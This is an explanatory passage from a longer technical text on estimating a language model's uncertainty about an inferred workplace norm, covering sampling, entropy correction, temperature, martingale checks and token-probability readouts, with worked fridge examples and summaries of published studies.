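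Grouping by verdicts can combine norms that grouping by paraphrase would separate. The asking norm and the consent norm mean different things, but they produce the same verdicts unless the probe cases include the shared milk. "Don't take food with a label" and "don't take food with a name on it" also differ in meaning, since a label might show only a date, but they produce the same verdicts if every label in the probe cases is a name.

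Grouping the sampled norms by their verdicts is better for comparison with a reference posterior. A norm's likelihood depends only on its verdicts about the labelled cases, so Bayesian updating never changes the relative probability of two wordings that always agree. The weakness is that the groups depend on the probe cases. For each pair of candidate norms, the probe cases have to include at least one on which the two disagree.

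A model's norm can also be inferred from its verdicts, without asking the model to name it. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this for 21 models in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They wrote 43,200 short prompts in which one person helps or refuses to help another, whose reputation is good or bad, and asked each model whether the first person's reputation should now be good or bad. Each model's norm is then four numbers, the rates of "good" verdicts for each combination of the action and the recipient's reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing. They differed about refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, which some called bad and others excused. The prompts contained no labelled cases, so these are norms the models already had, much like a prior.

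These averages don't show which verdicts occur together. After the second fridge case, the Bayesian learner gives "violation" a probability near one half for both labelled and unlabelled food taken after asking. Under the ownership norm both are violations, and under the consent norm neither is. If the model gives both verdicts in the same conversation, they should therefore nearly always match, but they may also match because the first verdict influenced the second.

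### How many samples are enough

Twenty samples are too few to reliably detect a norm with little weight. The label norm has a weight of 0.01 after the three cases, and 20 samples miss it about 80% of the time. Even 200 samples miss it 11% of the time, and it takes about 275 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model gives a norm no weight.

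Small samples also make the model look more certain than it is. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024), a study of linguistic data, traces this result to Miller in 1955 and warns that entropy calculated from observed shares can be far too low. For $K$ norms and $N$ samples, a standard approximation puts the average shortfall at

$$\frac{K-1}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

For four norms and 20 samples, the estimated shortfall is 0.11 bits. An exact calculation for the fridge posterior gives 0.09, so the average estimate is 0.54 bits instead of 0.63. Random error matters more here because a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.27 bits. The rise from 0.63 to 1.29 bits after a contradictory fourth case is only about twice the random error in the difference between two such estimates. With 200 samples, the shortfall drops to about 0.01 bits and the standard deviation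 to 0.09.

*SENECA* (2026) describes one classic statistical correction for the shortfall, the Good-Turing estimate. It estimates the total probability of all the answers the sample missed by dividing the number of answers that occurred exactly once by the sample size. Chao and Shen's estimator uses this figure to shrink the observed shares, then gives extra weight to rare answers to account for others that the sample missed.

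In one plausible sample of 20 answers, 18 name the consent norm and two name the ownership norm. No answer occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing weight is zero, and the correction raises the entropy only from 0.47 to 0.51 bits. In another plausible sample, the counts are 17 consent, two ownership and one label. The uncorrected entropy is already too high at 0.75 bits, and the correction raises it to 0.96. Such corrections remove bias on average but can't reduce random variation between samples. They are most useful for free-text answers, where nobody knows how many norms the model might name. With a fixed list, the experimenter can see which norms are missing and collect more answers.

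### Temperature and best guesses

The calculations so far assume sampling at temperature 1, where the model names each norm in proportion to its weight. If the model picks the norm as a single token, such as a letter, a temperature of $T$ raises each weight to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At temperature 0.5, the consent norm's weight rises from 0.88 to 0.99 and norm entropy drops from 0.63 to 0.10 bits. At temperature 2, the weight is 0.64 and the entropy is 1.43 bits. The chance that all 20 samples name the consent norm is 78% at temperature 0.5, compared with 8% at temperature 1.

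If the answer is a single token, an experimenter who knows the temperature can reverse this calculation, as long as the rarer norms still appear in the sample. No such formula exists when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning and the resulting norm depends on all of them.

Some models may name their best guess every time, at any temperature. Such a model would name the consent norm in all 20 samples, giving an estimated norm entropy of zero, even if its predictions for probe cases reflected a weight of 0.88. Training that rewards correct answers favours this behaviour. If the posterior is right, a model that always names the consent norm is correct 88% of the time, while one that names norms in proportion to their weights is correct 78% of the time. Identical answers across samples therefore don't show that the model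 is certain. The same model may give quite different weights when asked for its confidence.

### Repeated prompts and reworded prompts

Repeating one prompt measures only the variation from random decoding. Rewording the prompt, while leaving the labelled cases as they are, often changes the answer too. If an experimenter uses several wordings $v$ equally often, the entropy of all the answers together has two parts:

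$$H(n) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[H(n \mid v)\big] + I(n; v)$$

The expectation is the entropy of the answers to repeats of one wording, averaged over wordings, and the mutual information is the entropy due to differences between wordings. Suppose a model always names the consent norm under half the wordings and the ownership norm under the other half. The answers to any one wording would have zero entropy, while the combined answers would have 1 bit. For a Bayesian learner the mutual information would be zero, because a new wording is not evidence about the fridge. An experimenter who doesn't separate the two parts may mistake sensitivity to wording for uncertainty about the norm.

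Pires and his co-authors ran all their prompts at temperature zero, so the variation they found came from their five wordings, the names of the people and the kind of help requested. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts changed little across the prompts, while Grok 2's varied widely. Repeating a single prompt would have shown almost none of this variation. A 50% rate of "good" verdicts might reflect a model applying one norm to requests for money and another to requests for food, rather than uncertainty between the two.

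van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of variation. They took 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models choose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". For 200 of the stories they sampled each model 15 times at temperature 0.4. They also rewrote the stories in 11 ways that kept the central conflict, for example by changing a trivial detail or telling the story in the third person.

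Entropy across repeats predicted which verdicts would change when a story was rewritten. To keep the two measurements separate, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from 14 of the runs and counted changes against the remaining one. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. On a scale where 1 means that all five verdicts are equally common, each rewrite had a 15% to 25% chance of changing the verdict for stories with an entropy of about 0.05, and a 35% to 55% chance for stories with an entropy of 0.4. Spread across repeats is therefore some evidence of how settled a judgement is, but it accounts for only 5% to 24% of the variation in how often verdicts changed.

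The low temperature probably hid some of the uncertainty. If a model picks between two verdicts in one token, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, it picks the more likely one 97% of the time at temperature 0.4.

Different changes to the prompt had very different effects:

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (disagreement across three repeats) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
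| Small edits, such as a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Added remarks meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message | 22.5% |
| Removing the instructions and the list of verdicts | 55.0% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three repeats for 96% of stories. But 39% of its verdicts changed when the same instructions were moved to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers use for general instructions. Repeating the prompt alone would have made it seem the most certain of the four models. These figures do not measure weights over norms, because the stories came without labelled cases and a verdict can change without the norm changing. They are still a good reason to sample a fridge prompt in several wordings and formats, and to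 report the variation between those versions separately from the variation between repeats.

### Having the model continue the cases

Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty by having it generate further verdicts. Unlike a single prediction, these can show whether a probability near one half comes from uncertainty between norms or from noisy verdicts. For example, after case 2, the Bayesian learner gives "violation" a probability of 0.48 for unlabelled food taken after asking. A learner that is sure bystanders judge such cases at random and call 48% of them violations would give the same probability.

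The two learners agree about the next verdict but differ once there are several in a row on the same kind of action:

| | Weight split between two norms | Sure that verdicts are random |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next verdict is "violation" | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| The same, after one more "violation" | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| The same, after one more "permitted" | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Probability that the next two verdicts match | 0.82 | 0.50 |
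| Share of "violation" in a very long sequence | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.48 |

The learner with split weights updates on each verdict it generates, so each sequence drifts towards one norm. In about 47% of its long sequences, the share of verdicts that are violations settles at 90%, as the ownership norm predicts. In the rest, it settles at 10%. The proportion of sequences that settle on each norm is that norm's posterior probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, make the general point that a learner's epistemic uncertainty can be determined from sampled sequences but not from single predictions.

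For a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the labelled cases and sample a verdict for a new action.
2. Add the action and the verdict to the prompt as if they were another labelled case.
3. Repeat until the sequence is long enough, then find the norm that fits the generated verdicts best.
4. Generate many such sequences and count how often each norm wins.

The generated cases have to vary. For example, the label norm and the consent norm both permit taking unlabelled food after asking, so verdicts on that case can't distinguish between them.

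### The martingale property

The counts form a proper posterior only if the model's predictions satisfy a condition called the martingale property. For any number of steps $k$, the prediction for the next case must equal the prediction for the case $k$ steps ahead, averaged over everything the model might generate in between:

$$p(z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n})$$

The learner with split weights passes. Its probability of "violation" rises to 0.81 with probability 0.48 and falls to 0.17 with probability 0.52, so the average stays at 0.48. The generated verdicts contain no new information about the office, so they should not change the average prediction. Falck et al. call it "introspective hallucination" when they do. If the condition holds, the predictions along each sequence converge, and the distribution of their limits across sequences is the martingale posterior.

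The martingale property follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases doesn't affect their joint probability. A Bayesian learner that treats the cases as independent given the norm is always exchangeable. A model that violates the martingale property on such cases is therefore not using Bayes' rule, but a model that satisfies it might still not be Bayesian.

Falck and his co-authors tested this on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some experiments, GPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used three artificial tasks, and told the models what kind of process had produced the data:

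- a biased coin that came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a bell curve with a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- patients described in words, where half had a symptom, and the chance of disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it.

For the coin and the bell curve, the models received $n$ = 20, 50 or 100 data points and generated 200 sequences of $n/2$ or $2n$ further points. For the patients, they generated 80 sequences, each half as long as the observed data. One check compared the average of the first half of each sequence with that of the second half. Another tested whether a generated value was linked to later changes. Falck and his co-authors ran a Bayesian learner through the same procedure to find the range of results that chance alone would produce.

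When given 50 coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within that range, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Models left the range more often when they generated 100 flips. In the bell curve test with a mean of −1 and 100 data points, every tested model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on the patients, and both failed.

Long sequences are a severe test, as Falck and his co-authors acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. They therefore discarded outlying sequences and gave most weight to the short ones. Failures on short sequences are thus stronger evidence against Bayesian updating than failures on long ones.

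They also checked whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate. In the coin task, the width of a Bayesian learner's posterior after $n$ flips shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many flips should halve it. Using a fair coin, they had each model generate sequences of $n/2$ further flips, estimated the coin's bias from each sequence, and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, which had also done best on the martingale checks with coins, came closer to the Bayesian rate but didn't match it. Falck and his co-authors suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3.

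The conclusion that in-context learning is not Bayesian is well supported for these models and tasks, but it is harder to apply to three cases about a fridge. With 50 flips, the choice of prior hardly affects the Bayesian range, so a model outside it is inconsistent with almost any reasonable prior. With three cases, the prior matters much more, and a model could fall outside the range just because its prior differs from the one used to compute the range. A sequence of length $n/2$ would also contain only one or two verdicts, too few to identify a norm.

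### Later ways of separating the two kinds of uncertainty

*From Drift to Coherence* applies the martingale check to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B each answered the same question many times within one conversation, with their earlier answers in view. Because the answers were single letters, the experimenters could read the exact probabilities at each step. In the example they analyse most closely, average predictions drifted for about five answers and then stabilised. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. Further training that rewarded the model when its early predictions matched its later ones also removed most of it.

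The early drift lowered accuracy. With no starting answers, Llama 3.1 8B got 50% of the questions in CommonsenseQA right, compared with 78% when asked directly. Five starting answers brought it back to 78%. But less drift did not always mean better calibration. In the same test, adding the starting answers increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20, and only the further training reduced it, to 0.07.

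When a model is sampled repeatedly, copying can look like epistemic uncertainty about a norm. A model that simply repeated its earlier answers in proportion to how often they had occurred would satisfy the martingale property, and its sequences would still settle on different answers. Answering the same question again also adds no labelled cases, so the method measures how stable an answer is, not how the model responds to evidence.

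Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, avoid long sequences altogether. They add one imagined case $z$ to the prompt, with each possible answer $u$ in turn, and calculate how uncertain the model still is about the case of interest:

$$V_a = \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[H(y \mid x, u, z, D)\big]$$

For a Bayesian learner, one extra answer can remove some or all of the epistemic part but none of the aleatoric part, so $V_a$ is at least the aleatoric part, and the total minus $V_a$ is at most the epistemic part. The method tests several imagined cases and keeps the one with the lowest $V_a$.

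After case 2 of the fridge example, the total uncertainty about unlabelled food taken after asking is 1.00 bit. If the imagined case is another of the same kind, the average remaining entropy is 0.68 bits, so the epistemic part is at least 0.32 bits, compared with its true value of 0.53 bits.

The bound requires a Bayesian model, so Jayasekera and his co-authors try to make the language model's predictions closer to Bayesian. They average its predictions over shuffled orderings of the labelled cases, and reject imagined cases that change the average too much. With Qwen2.5 14B on artificial classification tasks, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as examples accumulated and was largest far from the examples. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty stayed fairly stable and was highest where the classes overlapped. This is the right pattern, but the shuffling and filtering helped to produce it, so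 it doesn't show that the model would behave the same way without them.

They also tried the martingale posterior on their own tasks. Its results depended heavily on the statistical model they fitted to the generated data, and its total uncertainty did not match the entropy of the language model's predictions. In the fridge example, the list of candidate norms serves as that statistical model, so fitting a different list to the same generated verdicts could give a different result.

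In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations instead. They find the 20 attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another, that contribute most to learning a task from examples. For a given prompt, they add up the outputs of these heads and inject the sum into one of the model's layers as a stand-in for the concept the model has inferred. They use the entropy of the resulting prediction as their estimate of the aleatoric part, and the rest of the total entropy as the epistemic part.

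To test this, they flipped a growing share of the example labels, which should raise the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions about word meanings, the estimate's rank correlation with the share of flipped labels was 0.80 for Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy and 0.73 for the plain entropy of the prediction. For Llama 2 7B, all three correlations were below 0.2. The gain over plain entropy is modest, and the method needs access to the model's internal activations, which commercial providers rarely give.

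The method is also only loosely connected to posterior sampling, and Chung and his co-authors call the connection "indirect and interpretive". In theory, the method should average over many concepts drawn from the posterior, but in practice they use a single injection because they found that more made little difference. The method may detect noisy labels in a fridge prompt, but it gives no weights for the ownership norm or the consent norm.

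## Reading token probabilities

Sampling estimates probabilities that the model has already computed. If the provider reveals those probabilities, an experimenter can read them from a single run, without sampling error. They can be the probabilities of a verdict on a probe case, of the letter that stands for a candidate norm, or of a norm written out in full.

### The verdict on a probe case

The experimenter shows the model the labelled cases, describes a new action and ends the prompt with "Verdict:". The next-token probabilities of "violation" and "permitted" then give the predictive probability. Some probability goes to other tokens, such as "It" or "This", so the experimenter divides by the total for the two words:

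$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{p_v}{p_v+p_p}$$

The formula assumes that the lost probability would have split in the same proportions. If "violation" has 0.60 and "permitted" 0.15, the formula gives 0.80 for "violation". But the other 0.25 could belong entirely to sentences that reach one of the two verdicts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85. Asking for a one-word reply usually makes the lost probability much smaller.

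The labels can also distort the result. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that corrects for biases towards the label most common among the examples, the labels nearest the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. In the fridge prompt, two of the three verdicts are "violation" but the last is "permitted", so the first bias favours "violation" and the second favours "permitted".

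That method replaces the action with a placeholder, such as "N/A", and rescales the probabilities so that both labels are equally likely for the placeholder. In norm learning, this can remove real evidence. After case 2, the Bayesian learner's probability of "violation", averaged over the four kinds of action, is 0.69. If all four kinds are equally common, 0.69 is also the correct probability for an unspecified action, and forcing it to 0.5 would discard part of what the learner inferred.

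A safer correction is to replace the verdicts with the codes 1 and 2, run the prompt again with the codes swapped throughout, and average the log odds of a violation across the two runs. This cancels any constant preference for one code. Shuffling the labelled cases reduces the bias towards recent labels without changing the reference posterior.

### The letter of a norm

The experimenter can also list the four norms as options A to D, ask which one the office follows, and read the probabilities of the letters. Dividing each probability by their total gives a weight for each norm directly. The weights then sum to one, even if the model would have given a higher probability to a norm that isn't on the list.

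Models often favour some options regardless of their content. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between preferring a place in the list, such as the last, and preferring a letter, perhaps because "A" is more common in English than "D". Some of the models it tested avoided D. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting findings about which options models favour, but treats the size of the effect as well established.

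Suppose a model's weights match the reference posterior after case 3, but the letter A triples the probability of whichever norm it stands for:

| | Consent | Ownership | Norm entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter bias | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Ownership norm listed as A | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Consent norm listed as A | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The consent norm always has the highest probability, so a test that records only the model's top choice would find no bias. But the norm entropy varies by a factor of three.

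Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied such top choices in 41 open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. If a model sticks with one option throughout, its answers land once on every letter. Only questions whose answer changes can make some letters more common than others, which leads to an exact identity:

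$$\text{std}(f) = \text{FL} \times \text{std}(g)$$

Here $f$ is each letter's share of all answers, FL (the flip rate) is the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the order, and $g$ is each letter's share of the answers to those questions alone. The same overall bias can therefore come from many changes that slightly favor some letters or from a few that strongly favor them.

One of the two usual corrections is to divide each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter, which mainly reduces the lean and hardly changes the flip rate. The other is to ask each question with its options in two opposite orders and multiply each option's two probabilities. This removes about a third of the flips, though some of those questions settle on a wrong answer. Ok and his co-authors got the best results by combining the corrections. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes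 a similar combination that Zhang and colleagues tested on tasks with 20 options, where it reduced the flip rate from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18.

Multiplying an option's probabilities from two orderings gives the right top option, but it squares the weights, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. An experimenter who wants the weights can instead take the geometric mean over all four rotations, which avoids the squaring. It also exactly cancels the letter bias if the bias multiplies a letter's probability by the same factor every time.

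Ok and his co-authors also found that flips occur mostly on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. Option order is therefore most likely to change a model's answer when the labelled cases leave two norms about equally probable, as in the fridge example after case 2, when the ownership and consent norms each have a weight of 0.47.

### The wording of a norm

The third readout needs no list in the prompt. The experimenter asks for the rule and computes the probability that the model would write a particular sentence $y$ after the prompt $x$. This is the product of its token probabilities:

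$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The experimenter calculates this for each candidate norm and divides by the total.

Every extra token multiplies the result by a number no greater than one, so longer norms tend to score lower. The fridge norms are an extreme case because "never take another's food" is also the beginning of "never take another's food without asking". If the experimenter leaves out the full stop, the consent norm can never score higher than the ownership norm, whatever the labelled cases are. Including the full stop fixes this, because the model then divides its probability between ending the sentence and continuing it.

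Researchers often correct for length by averaging the log probabilities of the tokens. This can help find the best answer, but it distorts the relative weights of the norms. Suppose the model would write the consent norm in exactly these words with probability 0.009 and the ownership norm with probability 0.001. If the norms are seven and five tokens long, the averages correspond to probabilities of 0.51 and 0.25 per token, and the odds shrink from nine to one to about two to one.

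Different wordings of the same norm also compete for probability. Holtzman and his co-authors call this surface form competition. Their example is a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle". Similarly, "ask before you take someone's food" takes probability from the listed wording of the consent norm. If the ownership norm has fewer common wordings, its measured weight will be too high.

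*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by adding up, for each option $\ell$, the difference between the probability of all its wordings $G_\ell$ and that of the listed one:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell}\big(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

If the total probability of unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, counting those strings towards the norms they express cannot change which option comes first, but it can change the weights. Suppose the listed wordings of the consent and ownership norms have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and other strings have 0.15. If all the other strings express the ownership norm, its weight is 0.45, which is still below the consent norm's 0.55. Normalising over the listed wordings alone would give the ownership norm a weight of 0.35.

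Holtzman and his co-authors correct for rare wordings by dividing the probability of an answer after the full question by its probability after a short, neutral prompt:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the ratio raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy to 58%, compared with 33% for raw probability and 44% for the length-adjusted average. But no method was best on every dataset. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses an ending for a passage, the length-adjusted average reached 77% and the ratio 54%.

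For norms, the neutral prompt could be "The rule about the fridge is". Dividing by the probability after this prompt removes the model's preference for common wordings, but it also removes its prior for the norm, so the result is closer to a likelihood than to a posterior. For the model that starts with a prior of 0.7 for the ownership norm, the ratio would give the consent norm 0.88 after three cases instead of the correct 0.55. The ratio is therefore useful for measuring how much the cases changed the weights, but not the weights themselves.

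### From verdict probabilities to norm weights

Verdict probabilities avoid the competition between wordings of a norm, but the experimenter has to work back from them to the norms. Four probe cases cover every combination of labels and asking:

| Probe case | Norms that forbid it | Probability of "violation" after three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled, not asked | ownership, label, consent | 0.89 |
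| Unlabelled, not asked | ownership, consent | 0.88 |
| Labelled, asked | ownership, label | 0.19 |
| Unlabelled, asked | ownership | 0.18 |

With 10% label noise, each probability is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the total weight of the norms that forbid the action. The last row gives the ownership norm a weight of (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.10. The difference between the last two rows gives the label norm 0.01, and the difference between the second and last rows gives the consent norm 0.88. The open-fridge norm gets the remaining 0.01.

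A model's probabilities will rarely fit so neatly, so the experimenter looks for the weights that come closest. If $P_j$ is the model's probability of "violation" for probe $j$, and $q_{nj}$ is the probability under norm $n$ (0.9 or 0.1 here), constrained least squares finds

$$\min_w \sum_j \Big(P_j - \sum_n w_n q_{nj}\Big)^2 \quad \text{with } w_n \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_n w_n = 1$$

The four probabilities also have to satisfy a consistency equation, where each $P$ is a probability of "violation":

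$$P(\text{labelled, not asked}) = P(\text{unlabelled, not asked}) + P(\text{labelled, asked}) - P(\text{unlabelled, asked})$$

After three cases, the equation is 0.89 = 0.88 + 0.19 − 0.18. It holds because only the label norm distinguishes labelled from unlabelled food, so adding a label raises the probability by the same amount whether or not the person asked. With 20 samples per probe, sampling error alone would give the difference between the two sides a standard deviation of about 0.16. Token probabilities have no sampling error, so they allow a much stricter test.

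The equation holds for any single noise rate, so it can't be used to find the rate. The four probabilities above fit any noise rate from 0 to about 0.11, with weights for the consent norm ranging from 0.70 to 0.90. A probe that all four norms permit, such as someone taking their own yoghurt, gives an estimate of the rate, because only noise could make that count as a violation.

A model whose probabilities don't satisfy the equation is not averaging over these four norms with one noise rate. Suppose its probabilities, in the order of the table, are 0.85, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. The right-hand side of the equation is then 0.65, which is 0.20 too low. Least squares still gives plausible weights of 0.44 for consent, 0.25 for label, 0.19 for ownership and 0.13 for the open fridge. The only sign of the problem is that the fitted probabilities differ from the model's by 0.05 on every probe, so experimenters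 should report this error along with the weights.

The failure has several possible explanations. The model may be using a fifth norm, "never take another's labelled food without asking". A weight of 0.25 on that norm would fit the four probabilities exactly, but with five norms these probes leave no equation to check. The model may also assume that bystanders make fewer mistakes about blatant offences than about doubtful ones. It may judge each case by its resemblance to the examples instead of using norms. Or it may weigh the norms correctly but put all its probability on the likelier verdict. That would turn the correct probabilities after case 2, which are 0.90, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.48, into 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the two sides of the equation would be 1 and 2.

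Passing the test isn't proof either. A model can pass by giving "violation" a probability of 0.5 for everything, or by adding one fixed amount for a label and another for not asking, without representing any norm.

### A similar test with moral values

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a test of this kind to commercial models. They used one-sentence descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care. One described a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and another described a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. In each prompt, they paired violations of two different principles and asked the model which was morally worse, telling it to reply with only the number 1 or 2. They tested 21 pairs at each of six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders.

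Wasson and her co-authors requested the most probable first tokens from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and ran Llama 4 Maverick themselves. They set the temperature to 1 for the commercial services so the probabilities were unscaled, then normalised the probabilities of "1" and "2". Together, these two tokens had at least 98% of the probability in every model, and 99.99% in three of them.

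They then asked whether the choices could come from rankings of the principles. If a model drew a ranking at random each time, its choice probabilities would be a weighted average of the rankings' predictions, just as verdict probabilities are a weighted average of the norms' predictions. For any three principles $x$, $y$ and $z$, this requires

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

where $P_{xy}$ is the probability of judging a violation of $x$ worse than a violation of $y$. With seven principles there are further conditions, so they used a linear program to look for non-negative weights over all 5,040 rankings that would reproduce the 21 probabilities. The five models, six levels of severity and two orders gave 60 sets of choices:

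| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| Every choice follows one ranking at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| Every choice follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Some weighted mixture of rankings reproduces the choices | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best overall, but only five of its 12 sets fitted a mixture, and none of the sets from Gemini or Llama did. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

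When Wasson and her co-authors averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a mixture. They call this an artefact, because the averaged rankings often matched none of the individual sets. But averaging the two orders also cancels some of the preference for the first or second position, so that bias may have hidden part of the structure in the individual sets. It is hard to tell whether it did, because their average combined both orders with all six levels of severity. The same problem affects the fridge equation. Gaps of 0.2 under one wording and −0.2 under another average to zero, so an experimenter should check each wording before averaging.

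These results are a strong reason not to assume that a model's token probabilities come from weights over a set of principles or norms. They are weaker evidence that no such weights exist, because even a near miss fails the mixture test. The prompts also contained no labelled cases, so the study doesn't show how the probabilities would change with evidence.

### Near-certainty about a coin

*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek on ten requests with obvious correct probabilities, such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die". Each prompt asked for only the result and was run five times. When asked to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of about 1.0. When the prompt specified a fair coin, the probability was still above 0.99, and the entropy for GPT-4.1 was 0.008 bits instead of the correct 1 bit.

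GPT-4.1 also gave the die roll "4" a probability of 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. Both models described the correct odds in separate conversations, but their token probabilities evidently didn't follow those odds. Toney-Wails and Wails note that Lovering and colleagues had found similar failures on word problems that stated the number of marbles of each colour in a bag.

A model asked to flip a coin has to name only one outcome, so "heads" is a valid reply, and the models' probabilities were wrong only as a simulation of the coin. But a model asked which norm an office follows also has to give one answer, so a letter readout, like repeated sampling, may show only the model's best guess. An experimenter can first test the readout with known odds, for example by telling the model that the office drew its norm from a hat containing six slips for one norm and four for another.

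### After the model has reasoned

All these readouts are simplest when the model answers immediately, because the probability of a final answer otherwise depends on the reasoning before it. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, represent all the texts a model could write as a tree, in which each branch carries the probability of the next token given the path so far. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is then an average over every reasoning text $r$ that could come before it:

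$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid r, x)$$

Suppose that in 88% of runs a model reasons its way to the consent norm and then gives that norm's letter a probability of 0.99, while in the rest it reasons its way to the ownership norm and gives the consent norm 0.01. The overall probability of the consent norm is 0.87, but no single run would show this, so the experimenter has to sample many runs and average the final probabilities. When the reasoning almost determines the answer, as it does here, this average is hardly more precise than a count of the answers, and token probabilities lose their main advantage.

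Wasson and her co-authors turned reasoning off for this reason. This gives a well-defined probability, but only for answers given without reasoning. They mention earlier studies in which models reached different conclusions when they could elaborate first, and leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more coherent.

### Which providers still expose the numbers

Developers are losing access to token probabilities for many of the newest commercial models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so token probabilities are unavailable for those two models.

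Token probabilities may not be fully available in practice, even when a model officially supports them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested OpenAI's earlier models with reasoning off. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, one user could get the probability of the top token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused a server error. The top token's probability is nearly enough when the model chooses between "violation" and "permitted", but not when it chooses among four letters. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, though not from its smaller version.

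Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user reported that they had worked for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then stopped (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply was that the change was intentional and Gemini 3 models no longer return token probabilities.

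Wasson and her co-authors had to exclude Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities. Between January and April 2026, they could get probabilities for only the five most probable tokens from DeepSeek and the eight most probable from Grok. If a norm's letter isn't among the tokens returned, its probability is at most that of the least probable token returned. Toney-Wails and Wails put the missing probability into a single "other" category, which they say slightly underestimates the entropy.

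With an open-weight model, an experimenter can compute the probability of every token and score whole sentences as well as letters. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini 3, the experimenter has to sample answers or ask the model for its confidence.

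## Asking the model for its confidence

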